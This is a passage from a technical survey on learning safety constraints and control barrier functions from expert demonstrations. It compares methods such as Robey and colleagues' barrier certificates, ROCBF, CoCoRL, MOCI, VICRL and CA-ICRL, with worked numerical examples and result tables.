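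Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use fewer samples by spacing them unevenly. They prove that the gap can be wider deep inside the safe set, where $h$ is further above 0. Suppose that at every sample, $h$ after one step is at least half its previous value plus 0.2. The next value is then at least 0.2 from the edge of the safe set, where $h$ is 0, and at least 0.7 from a state where $h$ is 1. If $h$ has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and the dynamics have one of 1, the allowed gap is 0.1 at the edge and 0.35 where $h$ is 1.

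In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) instead join the samples into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. The allowance for error in each triangle depends on that triangle's size, so the samples need to be dense only where the condition is hard to satisfy. They tested the method only in two dimensions, and the standard way of building such triangles becomes difficult beyond six dimensions.

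Neither method removes the exponential growth. In a unit cube with 12 dimensions, 93% of the volume lies within 0.1 of a face, so sampling the interior sparsely saves little. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) reports that choosing samples adversarially improves efficiency but does not eliminate this "curse of dimensionality". For a related kind of certificate, *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives an error bound that shrinks like $N^{-1/(d+2)}$ with $N$ random samples in $d$ dimensions. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples in two dimensions and 16,384 times as many in 12.

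Guarantees of this type also require engineers to start the system repeatedly and collect data each time, according to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026). This is a practical obstacle with recorded demonstrations, because the expert has already decided where the samples are.

### Why a larger margin does not help

The allowed gap is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant $L$, but a larger margin can also require a larger $L$, because $h$ must fall from positive values at safe samples to negative values at unsafe ones. Suppose $h$ must be at least 0.2 at safe samples and at most −0.2 at unsafe ones, and a safe and an unsafe sample lie 0.1 apart. Then $h$ must fall by at least 0.4 over that distance, so $L$ must be at least 4 and the allowed gap is at most 0.05. Doubling both margins doubles the required $L$, so the limit stays at 0.05. Adding samples can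 lower the limit, because a safe and an unsafe sample only 0.05 apart would require an $L$ of at least 8, which reduces the allowed gap to at most 0.025 with the original margins.

Robey and colleagues' way out is a buffer. They require a positive value only at demonstrated states whose distance from every unsafe sample is at least

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{safe}}+\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}}{L}$$

where $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the two margins. With margins of 0.2 and $L=2$, this distance is 0.2. Closer to the unsafe samples, $h$ may be negative even at states the expert visited.

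The buffer shrinks the certified set. At a slope of 2, $h$ rises from −0.2 to zero over a distance of 0.1, so the method can't certify any state within 0.1 of an unsafe sample. If unsafe samples densely line the faces of a unit cube, the method can certify at most 64% of the cube in two dimensions and 7% in 12.

### Where the unsafe samples come from

Because every demonstration is safe, Robey and colleagues have to make up the unsafe samples. They put a thin layer around the covered region, pick states in it on a grid or at random, and label them all unsafe. Nobody has to visit these states or record an action there. The labels are meant to make $h$ negative all the way around the covered region, so that the certified set cannot extend beyond where the proof applies, and they are not evidence that the states are dangerous.

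Treating every state beyond the edge of the data as unsafe can rule out a lot of harmless space. If an expert always walks round a lawn, the inner edge of the path gets unsafe labels and the agent isn't allowed to step onto the grass. Robey and colleagues let the designer leave out these labels if every route from the lawn to danger crosses the certified path, since the barrier can stop the agent there. The designer must still know that the lawn contains no hazard, which demonstrations around its edge can't show without a further assumption, such as a convex safe set.

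Their first experiment shows that the certified set can have little to do with the true limits. The system has two state variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the only constraint is that neither may exceed 1. The demonstrations cover a ring around the origin with an outer radius of 0.47. They never came near either limit, but the method still had to label the states on both sides of the ring unsafe.

The coverage gap was 0.017 in the ring and 0.033 in the layer around it. The margin of 0.1 for safe samples allowed $h$ a slope of up to 6 near them, and the margin of 0.3 for unsafe samples allowed a slope of up to 9. The barrier condition was more demanding because its margin was only 0.01, and the amount by which it held could therefore vary by no more than 0.6 per unit of distance. Robey and colleagues calculated the constants at each sample and confirmed that all the conditions held. The certified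 set was a ring with an area of about 0.33, roughly half of the covered region, whereas the true safe set is infinite and includes the hole in the middle.

In a second experiment, two simulated aircraft had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. One barrier function was learned from demonstrations by an automatic controller, started in 400 random states, and another from people who flew the aircraft in a browser. Both kept the aircraft apart in every test, all of which began with the aircraft head-on. But the designers used states in which the aircraft were within 0.55 units of each other as the unsafe samples, so they had supplied the constraint themselves, with a 10% margin. They report no check that these neural networks met the theorem's conditions, so the result shows only that the method worked in the trials.

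### Imperfect sensors and models

A real car estimates its state from sensors and predicts its motion with a model, and both the estimate and the model have errors. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) assume a known bound on each error. They require an action that satisfies the barrier condition for every state and every version of the dynamics within these bounds.

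Sensing error also reduces the coverage gap that the condition allows. Suppose the condition allows a gap of 0.1 with perfect sensors. If the estimated state can be wrong by 0.06, the demonstrations must leave no gap larger than 0.04. If it can be wrong by 0.1 or more, even unlimited demonstrations are not enough, and the designer needs a better sensor, a larger margin or a flatter function.

They also changed the source of the unsafe samples. Sampling a layer around the data is generally impractical, so their algorithm, ROCBF, relabels some of the expert's states as unsafe. It lists the $k$ nearest neighbours of each demonstrated state and counts how often each state appears on the others' lists. States at the edge of the data appear on few lists, and ROCBF relabels the states whose count is below a threshold.

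In a driving simulator, the algorithm learned to keep a car in its lane from demonstrations of a left turn. It used $k=200$ and a threshold that relabelled 40% of the expert's states as boundary points. With exact state information, the car had one collision on a course it had not trained on. A second version used a neural network to estimate the car's distance from the middle of the lane from camera images. Its performance was further from the expert's, unsurprisingly, since the expert had exact information.

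The camera version assumed a sensing error of up to 0.1 and used a margin of 0.01 for the barrier condition. For the proof to hold, the amount by which the condition is satisfied would have to vary by less than 0.1 per unit of state. Lindemann and colleagues concede that satisfying every condition may be impossible in practice, and their algorithm requires only that the conditions hold "satisfactorily".

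### Labels from inverse constraint learning

The method in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* infers the unsafe set from demonstrations, given the dynamics and a *reference controller*, which pursues the same goal as the expert but ignores safety. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it describes earlier methods for learning barriers from demonstrations as relying on an unsafe set specified in advance.

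The method alternates between a constraint function and a barrier function:

1. It runs the reference controller from random starting states and labels each state it visits as safe or unsafe, according to whether the constraint function is below a threshold $\delta$.
2. It trains a neural barrier function on these labels, with a penalty for breaking the barrier condition.
3. It runs the reference controller again with the barrier function as a safety filter.
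4. It trains the constraint function towards 1 on the resulting states and −1 on the expert's, then starts again.

An unsafe label therefore means that the filtered controller goes somewhere the expert does not, which is better evidence of danger than a position at the edge of the data. With equal numbers of samples, an ideal constraint function exceeds a $\delta$ of 0.6 only where the controller goes more than four times as often as the expert. At a $\delta$ of 0.3, the ratio is 1.9. The paper used values between 0.3 and 0.6 for different tasks and found the results highly sensitive to the choice. It recommends choosing $\delta$ by performance on validation data, but if that means counting collisions, it requires already knowing what counts as a collision.

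The table compares the method with ROCBF and with a barrier function trained on the true labels. The pendulum had to stay within a range of angles and speeds, the car moved at constant speed past a square obstacle, and the quadrotor had to recover from a steep tilt without hitting the ground.

| Task | Outcome | ROCBF | Inferred labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Collisions | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
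| | Successes | 95.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | Collisions | 69.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| | Successes | 6.4% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | Collisions | 75.0% | 17.1% | 1.5% |
| | Successes | 0% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

ROCBF's results show that labelling too many states unsafe doesn't guarantee caution. In the pendulum task, ROCBF marked states near the goal as unsafe, although they were in the middle of the safe region. A filter built on contradictory or misplaced labels may have no good action available. However, the newer method has an advantage in this comparison because ROCBF doesn't use the reference controller, so it lacks information about where the expert departed from that controller.

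The quadrotor collided far more often when trained with inferred labels than with true ones, so most of its collisions probably came from wrong labels. Part of the problem was a shortcut that trains the barrier function only in the last round and searches a grid of possible actions before then. Without the shortcut, collisions fell from 17.1% to 9.3% and successes rose to 87.6%, while training took about 25% longer.

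The paper acknowledges that using neural barrier functions means giving up guarantees of correctness. Its training penalises violations of the barrier condition at sampled states but does not check whether the samples are close enough together for the condition to hold between them. So even a state surrounded by demonstrations is not proven safe.

### Outside the covered region

Robey and colleagues' theorem gives such a proof under its assumptions, but only for the covered region. Outside that region, smoothness limits $h$ to a range of values that widens with distance from the nearest sample. If $h$ is 0.2 at that sample and its Lipschitz constant is 2, its value at a distance of 1 can be anything from −1.8 to 2.2. $h$ can even become positive again just beyond the layer of unsafe samples. Robey and colleagues exclude such places by counting a state as certified only if it lies within the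 covered region or the layer.

The theorem guarantees that an agent starting in the certified set can stay there. It does not apply if a gust of wind blows the agent past the layer or a new task starts it on the far side. In the two-variable experiment, runs that started well outside the covered region also converged to the certified ring, and Robey and colleagues suggest that smoothness helped the function generalise. But these runs all started on the negative $x_1$ axis, away from both limits, so they are weak evidence about how the function would behave near a hazard that no demonstration had approached.

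## Filling gaps with demonstrations of several tasks

Assuming smoothness only lets a learner judge states close to a sample. To learn about states farther away, it can find an expert who has a reason to go there. In the lion cartoon, the original expert gives no evidence about the bridge far upstream, but a second expert whose destination is upstream would. If the second expert crosses that bridge, it is allowed, and if the expert makes a long detour to avoid it, something on it is probably forbidden.

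A good set of tasks produces both visits and detours. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), which describes a system for controlling robots through language, deliberately collects both. For each example task, the unsafe region changes the best path in half of the demonstrations and doesn't affect it in the other half.

Pooling the evidence assumes that all the experts obey the same constraint. If a bridge is closed to lorries but open to cars, a car's crossing would wrongly suggest that lorries are allowed to cross too. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Qiao and colleagues that handles such mixed data by inferring which expert produced each trajectory and learning a separate constraint for each expert. This leaves less data for each constraint, so some of the benefit of pooling is lost.

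### One constraint for many policies

Kim and colleagues treat the problem as a game. There are $K$ tasks, each with a known reward $r_k$, an expert $\pi_E^k$ and a *policy player*. A single *constraint player* chooses one cost function for all of them from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidates, leaving out any candidate under which an expert would exceed a budget of zero. Each round has two steps:

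1. Each policy player finds the policy $\pi^k$ that earns the most reward $r_k$ within the budget under the current cost function.
2. The constraint player picks the cost function that best separates all the policies so far from the experts:

$$c \leftarrow \arg\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}}\; \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{j}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J_c(\pi^k_j) - J_c(\pi_E^k)\Big] - R(c)$$

Here $j$ indexes the rounds, $T$ is the number of steps in a trajectory, and $R$ is a regulariser that stops the choice from oscillating between rounds.

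With one task, the constraint player has an incentive to forbid everything the expert did not do, but with several, putting a high cost on a cell that any expert uses lowers its score. Qadri and colleagues make the same point with their formula for the ideal classifier, $\log(\rho_L/\rho_E)$. With several tasks, $\rho_E$ becomes the sum of all the experts' visits, so a state's cost is no longer infinite once any expert visits it.

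The tasks share a cost function, but the penalty can differ between them. Lindner and colleagues give an example in which no shared penalty could work. An agent may take each of two actions at most half the time, so every expert has to split its time evenly. One expert earns 1 from either action, while another earns 0 from the first action and 1 from the second. Under any penalty that leaves the first expert indifferent, the second expert does best by always taking the second action. Kim and colleagues' method gives each task its own multiplier $\lambda$ on the cost. If the first action costs 0 and the second costs 1, a multiplier of 0 for the first expert and 1 for the second makes both indifferent.

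### What the guarantee covers

Kim and colleagues give conditions under which the demonstrations would identify the constraint exactly. They require as many different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs (400 for a 10-by-10 grid with four actions), and each expert must use up the whole budget. Each must also take every possible action in every reachable state at least occasionally. No expert who obeys a hard constraint does that, and if one did, there would be no unseen states. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems.

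The main theorem is about new tasks instead. It assumes that the training tasks and the new ones are drawn at random from the same distribution, and that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true constraint. With enough training tasks, the algorithm very probably finds a cost function under which policies trained on new tasks have, on average, at most $(\bar\epsilon + 3\epsilon)T$ more true cost than the experts and earn at most $2\epsilon T$ less reward. Here $\epsilon$ is a chosen tolerance, and $\bar\epsilon$ measures how far the constraint player's choices fell short of the best fixed choice, a gap that shrinks towards zero over the rounds.

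The theorem doesn't establish the cost of any particular unseen state. It works because new tasks from the same distribution rarely lead to states that didn't matter in any earlier task. The average over tasks can also be low even if a rare task has many violations. The bound is very loose. For 100 steps, 1,000 candidate constraints, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof require about 21 million tasks, and the result still allows 30 units of extra cost per trajectory.

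### Ten goals in one maze

A single task can be sufficient if $\mathcal{F}$ is narrow enough. Kim and colleagues gave the simulated robot Ant a hidden speed limit of 0.75 and restricted the learned constraint to a linear function of speed. From 20 demonstrations of one task, the method recovered the limit to within 0.006. The learned limit also applies in places the expert never went, because the constraint depends only on speed and not on location.

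Walls are harder, because you can infer little about walls elsewhere from a wall in one place. In a second experiment, Ant had to cross a maze whose walls it could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. The experiment had ten tasks, one for each cell in the right-hand column, and each task had two possible starting points. A neural network learned the constraint, and Kim and colleagues checked its average output in each cell of a 10-by-10 grid. The true maze has 36 wall cells and 64 free ones.

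| Training data | Wall cells found | Free cells marked as wall |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 36 | 15 |
| Ten separate networks, average | 36 | 16 |
| Ten separate networks, maximum | 36 | 33 |
| All ten tasks together | 36 | 0 |

The network trained on one task put a false wall on seven of the ten goals. Training on all ten tasks together reproduced the maze exactly at this resolution. The policies matched the experts' reward and safety on every task after one round.

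The separate networks did poorly partly because of how Kim and colleagues combined them. They took the maximum, which forbids a cell if any network forbids it, so the gaps from all the tasks add up. The natural choice would be the minimum, which forbids a cell only if all ten networks do, but they don't report it. The goals also filled an entire side of the maze, so the tasks were unusually well placed to cover the maze.

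More tasks also require more computation, since the method trains a policy for every task in every round. For this reason, Qadri and colleagues, who used the same algorithm, stopped at about 200 tasks.

Demonstrations of more tasks don't help if $\mathcal{F}$ does not contain the true rule. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) tested rules that depend on the order of events, such as "avoid the blue region until you have reached the green one". A cost that depends only on the current state and action can't express this rule, because blue is forbidden before the visit to green and allowed afterwards. In new environments, Kim and colleagues' method broke such rules in more than 85.9% of runs. Cho and colleagues' method searches over logical formulas that include words such as "until" and "always". In one example, the formula it learned required staying 0.267 away from blue until within 0.081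 of green; the true distances were 0.25 and 0.08. Policies that satisfied the learned formula broke the true rule in 1.3% of runs.

### A safe set without known rewards

Unlike Kim and colleagues' method, Lindner and colleagues' Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) doesn't require information about what each expert was trying to achieve. It uses policies known to be safe to determine which other policies must also be safe.

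The designer describes each state and action by a list of numbers, its *features* $\mathbf{f}(s,a)$. For a car, these might be whether it is speeding and whether it is too close to the car in front. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals it produces on average:

$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

CoCoRL assumes that every true cost function is linear in the features, so that $c(s,a) = \phi\cdot\mathbf{f}(s,a)$ for some unknown weights $\phi$. The total cost of a policy is then $J_c(\pi) = \phi\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi)$. Now suppose that the feature expectations of a policy $\pi$ are a weighted average of those of the demonstrated policies $\pi_i$, with weights $w_i$ that are never negative and add up to 1. Its cost is the same weighted average of their costs:

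$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, J_c(\pi_i) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\, d = d$$

So $\pi$ is within the budget too, whatever $\phi$ and $d$ are. The same holds for any number of constraints. The set of safe policies is therefore *convex*, meaning that it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members. The policies that CoCoRL considers safe form the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, the smallest convex set that contains them all.

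Suppose one driver speeds 20% of the time and never tailgates, and another tailgates 20% of the time and never speeds. The hull is the line between them, so doing each 10% of the time is safe. Doing each 20% of the time is outside the hull, because the rule might limit the total. More surprisingly, never doing either is outside it as well. CoCoRL doesn't assume that speeding is bad, so it can't rule out a rule that requires some. A third driver who does neither extends the hull to a triangle:

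$$\text{speeding}\ge 0,\qquad \text{tailgating}\ge 0,\qquad \text{speeding}+\text{tailgating}\le 20\%$$

The convex hull of finitely many points can always be described by a finite set of linear inequalities. Each inequality acts as a learned cost function with its own budget, so an ordinary CMDP algorithm can find the best policy inside the hull for any new reward.

Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside the hull, the true constraints might be exactly the inequalities that describe the hull, in which case the demonstrations would look the same and the policy would be unsafe. Enlarging the safe set therefore requires a further assumption. For example, it would be enough to assume that speeding and tailgating never have negative costs to permit the driver who does neither.

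This guarantee only requires the demonstrations to be safe. If they are also optimal, we can prove that some policies are unsafe, even without knowing the rewards. Suppose speeding is the only feature, one driver speeds 10% of the time and another 20%, and each has a linear reward that is not indifferent between the two amounts. The driver at 20% must like speeding and would have done more of it if it were allowed, so anything above 20% is forbidden. With more features, many policies usually remain neither provably safe nor provably unsafe.

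### How many experts it takes

A small hull is safe but may exclude the best policies. Lindner and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of reward disappears as demonstrations accumulate, if rewards are linear in the features and new tasks come from the same distribution as the experts' tasks. The true safe set has a finite number of corners, and for any linear reward, at least one corner is optimal. Each optimal expert reveals a corner, and eventually the learner has seen every corner it needs for tasks from that distribution. With ten corners, the formula in the proof requires about 1,060 experts for a 95% chance of losing no reward on a new task.

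The paper also gives a bound for experts who are only approximately optimal, but it has little practical meaning. With ten corners, four features, a discount factor of 0.9 and moderately good experts, it requires more than $10^{18}$ demonstrations. Oddly, this number rises as the experts get closer to optimal.

The safety guarantee also has a practical weakness. It assumes exact feature expectations, but a learner has to estimate them from recordings. If a driver who speeds 20% of the time on average speeds for 60% of the only recorded trip, the hull will extend to 60%. Lindner and colleagues suggest using confidence intervals to build a smaller hull, but with little data this hull can be empty.

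### Left, right or straight through

Convexity seems unsafe when there is an obstacle in the way. If a pond lies across the direct route, and one expert passes 2 metres to the left of its centre while another passes 2 metres to the right, the average of their paths goes through the water.

But CoCoRL averages policies rather than paths. An agent can toss a coin before setting out and then follow one expert all the way, so it never enters the pond. Its feature expectations and expected cost are halfway between the experts', so it stays within any budget that both experts meet.

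Whether the hull also contains the path through the middle depends on the features. The table gives the value of several possible features as the agent passes the centre of the pond, with left as negative:

| Feature | Left | Right | Coin toss | Straight through | Is straight through in the hull? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Sideways position squared | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | No |
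| In the water (1 if true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| In the middle cell (1 if true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

If sideways position is the only feature, CoCoRL can't distinguish the coin toss from driving into the pond, and it permits both. The theorem does not apply here because the true cost is high in the middle and low on both sides, so it is not linear in sideways position. Squaring the position solves the problem, but CoCoRL then also rules out passing 3 metres to either side, where the feature would be 9.

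### The features decide what happens at unseen states

If every state is its own feature, no policy in the hull visits an unseen state, because that state's feature is zero in every demonstration and therefore in every weighted average of them. The coverage gap then makes no difference, since an unseen state next to a demonstration is just as forbidden as one far away. This again gives the maximal constraint set, at the level of states.

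Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in 10-by-10 grid worlds with 20 goals and ten cells that the agent could visit only a limited amount. Over 100 random trials, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, including when the goals changed or the movement became less noisy. Three baselines based on IRL produced unsafe policies, even one that was given the experts' rewards.

A much simpler baseline, which copied whichever expert did best under the new reward, performed exactly as well as CoCoRL until the dynamics changed. The two matched because, with a feature for every state and action, any reward is linear in the features, so its maximum over the hull of the demonstrations is at a corner, which is itself a demonstration. Kim and colleagues criticise CoCoRL for making the learner replay the experts' behaviour, which may do badly on a new task. They are right about these grid worlds when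 the dynamics stay the same. When the dynamics change, replaying an expert's actions becomes unsafe, but CoCoRL finds a new policy within the same limits.

The criticism is less convincing when the features are coarser. In Lindner and colleagues' second experiment, a simulated car turned left or right at a crossroads in every demonstration, and the new task was to go straight on. CoCoRL learned to do this safely, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned a high reward. The copying baseline failed because no expert had gone straight. In another test, CoCoRL's policies were still safe, unlike the copied policies, when the demonstrations came from traffic with defensive drivers and the evaluation used aggressive drivers.

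The car could go straight because Lindner and colleagues left the features for direction out when learning the constraint. The full description of the car had nine features, including one for each direction it could take, but they kept only four: speeding, being too close to another car, colliding and leaving the road. They explain that the method would also work with all nine, given more demonstrations and more varied ones. Some of those demonstrations would have to go straight, because if the feature for going straight is zero in every demonstration, the hull excludes going straight, however many left and right turns the learner has seen.

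The designers kept exactly the four features that the true constraints limit, so the demonstrations were needed only to show how much of each kind of danger was acceptable. If the road straight ahead had a hole in it and no feature recorded holes, the learned constraint would have let the car drive into it. A policy could also count as "safe" with collisions in up to 5% of steps, because the true budget allowed them. When the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, CoCoRL fell back on a controller that stopped before the crossroads, which was safe but earned no reward.

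### Separating shared rules from individual tastes

CoCoRL avoids the question of what each expert wanted. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to answer it. Their method, MOCI, takes a mixed pile of unlabelled trajectories and infers both the experts' preferences and the constraint they share. The designer specifies the number of groups. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

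1. It estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each group.
2. It adjusts each group's reward weights to fit the trajectories it probably produced.
3. It forbids unvisited states one at a time by Scobee and Sastry's greedy method, applied to all the trajectories together.

In the test, one group of experts liked walking on grass, another liked rocks, and neither could enter water. MOCI learned the constraint from ten trajectories per group on a 5-by-5 grid. Its mean squared error was 0.027, equivalent to getting about two-thirds of one cell wrong. The error was 0.25 for a version of Scobee and Sastry's method for random environments and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method.

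Separating the groups explains very little of this advantage. Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI with a single group, so one set of preferences had to fit both kinds of expert. Over 50 runs, the error was 0.0267 with one group and 0.0233 with two, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. The advantage more likely arises because MOCI fits the rewards to the demonstrations, while the older methods rely on a reward supplied in advance.

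The experiment also does not resolve the old ambiguity between penalties and prohibitions. Water is one of the terrain types in the reward, and MOCI learned a negative weight for it in both groups as well as a constraint against it.

A visit by either group shows that a state is allowed, but MOCI can still infer false constraints in states that neither group visits. In a 6-by-6 example, it correctly identified the water as forbidden but also forbade several ordinary tiles, including one near the top right that neither the grass-lovers nor the rock-lovers had visited. With the number of trajectories fixed at 20, the share of false prohibitions rose slightly as the grid grew and the experts covered less of it.

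## Measuring uncertainty about unseen states

Even demonstrations of several tasks leave some states unvisited. A learner that measured how much evidence supports each learned cost could avoid the states with uncertain costs or ask about them. Most methods don't measure this. In a table of 18 lines of work, Liu and colleagues mark 12 as assuming that the demonstrations fully cover the environment.

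### Randomness and ignorance

Suppose a bridge is slippery, and one crossing in ten ends in the river. Watching more crossings improves the estimate of that rate, but the outcome of the next crossing stays unpredictable. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from randomness in the world. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing data. In the lion cartoon, the learner doesn't know whether the bridge far upstream is forbidden or allowed because no demonstration went there. One crossing by the expert would remove this uncertainty.

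A feasibility of 0.5 fits both cases, so the learner needs at least one more number. Learners often use a *Beta distribution*, which gives the plausibility of every feasibility value between 0 and 1. Its parameters are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $\alpha-1$ and $\beta-1$ act roughly as counts of the observations for and against the state being feasible.

| Observations | $\alpha, \beta$ | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% likely to be above |
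|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 49 for, 49 against | 50, 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 9 for, 89 against | 10, 90 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The mean can't separate a state that nobody has observed from one with a long, mixed record, but the standard deviation can.

A cautious designer might replace the mean with the number in the last column. The unobserved state then scores 0.10, almost as low as the state that is probably forbidden. An agent that only has to stay safe can treat the two states alike, but someone deciding where to collect more demonstrations needs to distinguish them, because new data would probably change the conclusion about the unobserved state but not about the other.

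### A distribution over constraints

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), which replaces the classifier's single output with a Beta distribution. A neural network takes a state and action and returns the distribution's parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The algorithm draws a feasibility $\phi$ from the distribution and uses $1-\phi$ as the cost.

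Bayes' rule would give the correct distribution over constraints, but it is too hard to compute. VICRL instead trains an approximation $q$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi\mid\mathcal{D})\,\|\,p(\phi)\big)$$

The first term is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, as in Anwar and colleagues' method. The second keeps $q$ close to the *prior* $p(\phi)$, which is what the designer believes before seeing any data.

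In exact Bayesian inference, a state about which the data contain no information keeps its prior, as it should. VICRL loses this property because, to train on small batches, it sums the second term only over the state-action pairs in its dataset, so nothing ties unvisited states to the prior. The network extrapolates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for those states, and the values may describe a very narrow distribution.

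In HalfCheetah with a position limit, VICRL's policy broke the limit in none of the test runs, compared with 40% for Anwar and colleagues' method, and earned about a quarter more reward. In the swimming robot task, VICRL's policy broke the limit in 59% of runs and the other method's in 88%. The paper attributes these results to requiring the policy to satisfy every sampled constraint.

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that methods of this kind use the average constraint, which includes no measure of confidence. This objection holds when the budget limits only the expected total cost. The unobserved state and the state with 49 observations each way both have an expected cost of 0.5, so the policy treats them identically.

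VICRL also learned constraints on 7-by-7 grids, where the result is easy to inspect. Its policies closely matched the expert's, but in most settings the learned forbidden region was larger than the true one. The penalty for deviating from the prior had little effect on the size of the learned region.

### Treating the two kinds separately

In *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Liu (2024) account for randomness when they train the policy and for limited knowledge when they fit the constraint.

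To handle randomness, they learn the whole distribution of future cost instead of only its mean. The Bellman update still applies, with the distribution at one state equal to the immediate cost plus the discounted distribution at the next. They then limit the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which at level 0.25 is the average cost over the worst quarter of outcomes. Suppose a route has a cost of 0 with 95% probability and 10 otherwise. Its mean cost of 0.5 is within a budget of 1, but its CVaR is $0.05\times10/0.25 = 2$, which exceeds the budget. In a grid world where the agent already knew the forbidden cells, a policy trained with cost distributions kept further away from them than an ordinary Lagrangian policy, so a random slip was less likely to push the agent into one.

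For ignorance, Xu and Liu use *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so produces many slightly different networks from one. If $p_m$ is the feasibility that network $m$ predicts and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is, the epistemic uncertainty is

$$I = H\big(\text{average of } p_m\big) - \text{average of } H(p_m)$$

If two networks both predict 0.5, their predictions agree that the two outcomes are equally likely, and $I = 1 - 1 = 0$ bits. If one predicts 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but each prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so $I = 1 - 0.08 = 0.92$ bits. This disagreement suggests that the data don't determine the right prediction for the state.

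The method's use of this measure is less convincing. Its training objective rewards each network for high entropy on unfamiliar trajectories. This pushes the predictions of 0.99 and 0.01 both towards 0.5, where $I$ is zero, without adding any information about the state. The agent then has a cost of 0.5, which could again have either meaning.

The method also generates extra training data. It trains two *flow networks*, which treat trajectories like water in pipes. The flow into each state must equal the flow out, and the water drains at the final states of recorded trajectories. Choosing actions in proportion to their flow produces new trajectories that tend to end where the recorded ones did. One network learns from the expert's trajectories and supplies new "allowed" examples, and the other learns from the learner's and supplies "infeasible" ones. In three grid worlds, the extra trajectories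 removed some of the redundant prohibitions that Anwar and colleagues' method had inferred. But the reward for the flow depends only on where a path ends, so the method could also label a generated path "allowed" when it cuts through an obstacle on its way to the goal.

The main test used five simulated robots, with random noise added to every movement:

| Task | Violations, Anwar and colleagues | Violations, Xu and Liu | Reward, Anwar and colleagues | Reward, Xu and Liu |
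|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 67% | 7% | 343 | 1,714 |
| Ant | 52% | 42% | 965 | 1,314 |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 167 | 400 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 86% | 91 | 177 |
| Pendulum | 93% | 52% | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Xu and Liu's method earned more reward in every task, although three other methods had fewer violations in Ant. Violations fell by a large amount only in HalfCheetah and Pendulum, which were also the only tasks with a CVaR level of 0.25. The level was 0.95 in the other tasks, and an average over the worst 95% of outcomes exceeds the ordinary mean by at most about 5%. This suggests that caution about randomness, rather than better knowledge of unseen states, produced most of the improvement in safety, but the tasks also differ in other ways that could explain the pattern.

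### Choosing a confidence level

In CA-ICRL, a method by Subramanian and colleagues, the user chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and receives a constraint meant to be at least as strict as the true one with that probability. Subramanian and colleagues interpret a trajectory's feasibility as the share of people who would judge it safe, and describe their uncertainty about that share with a Beta distribution. At a 90% confidence level, the algorithm uses the value that the share has a 90% chance of exceeding, which is the cautious number in the last column of the first table.

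A network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, which count as fractions of an observation for and against feasibility. If no demonstration resembles the trajectory and every comparison yields zero, the distribution is the same as with no observations, and the cautious feasibility is 0.10. Ten demonstrations that each count fully in favour raise it to 0.81, and a hundred raise it to 0.98. More data therefore loosens the constraint at the same level of confidence.

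The cap of one observation per demonstration is important because the training objective depends on the Beta distribution only through the cautious value. Without the cap, a network free to choose any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could learn the same constraint whatever confidence the user requested.

With the confidence set to 70%, violations fell below 30% in every simulated robot task except Pendulum. In Walker, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward, as intended. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish the claimed guarantee. A constraint that is slightly too loose can lead to a violation on every run, while one that is far too loose can lead to none if exploiting it wouldn't increase the policy's reward. Subramanian and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times, so they could have counted how many of the learned constraints were strict enough.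 They acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a policy without violations.

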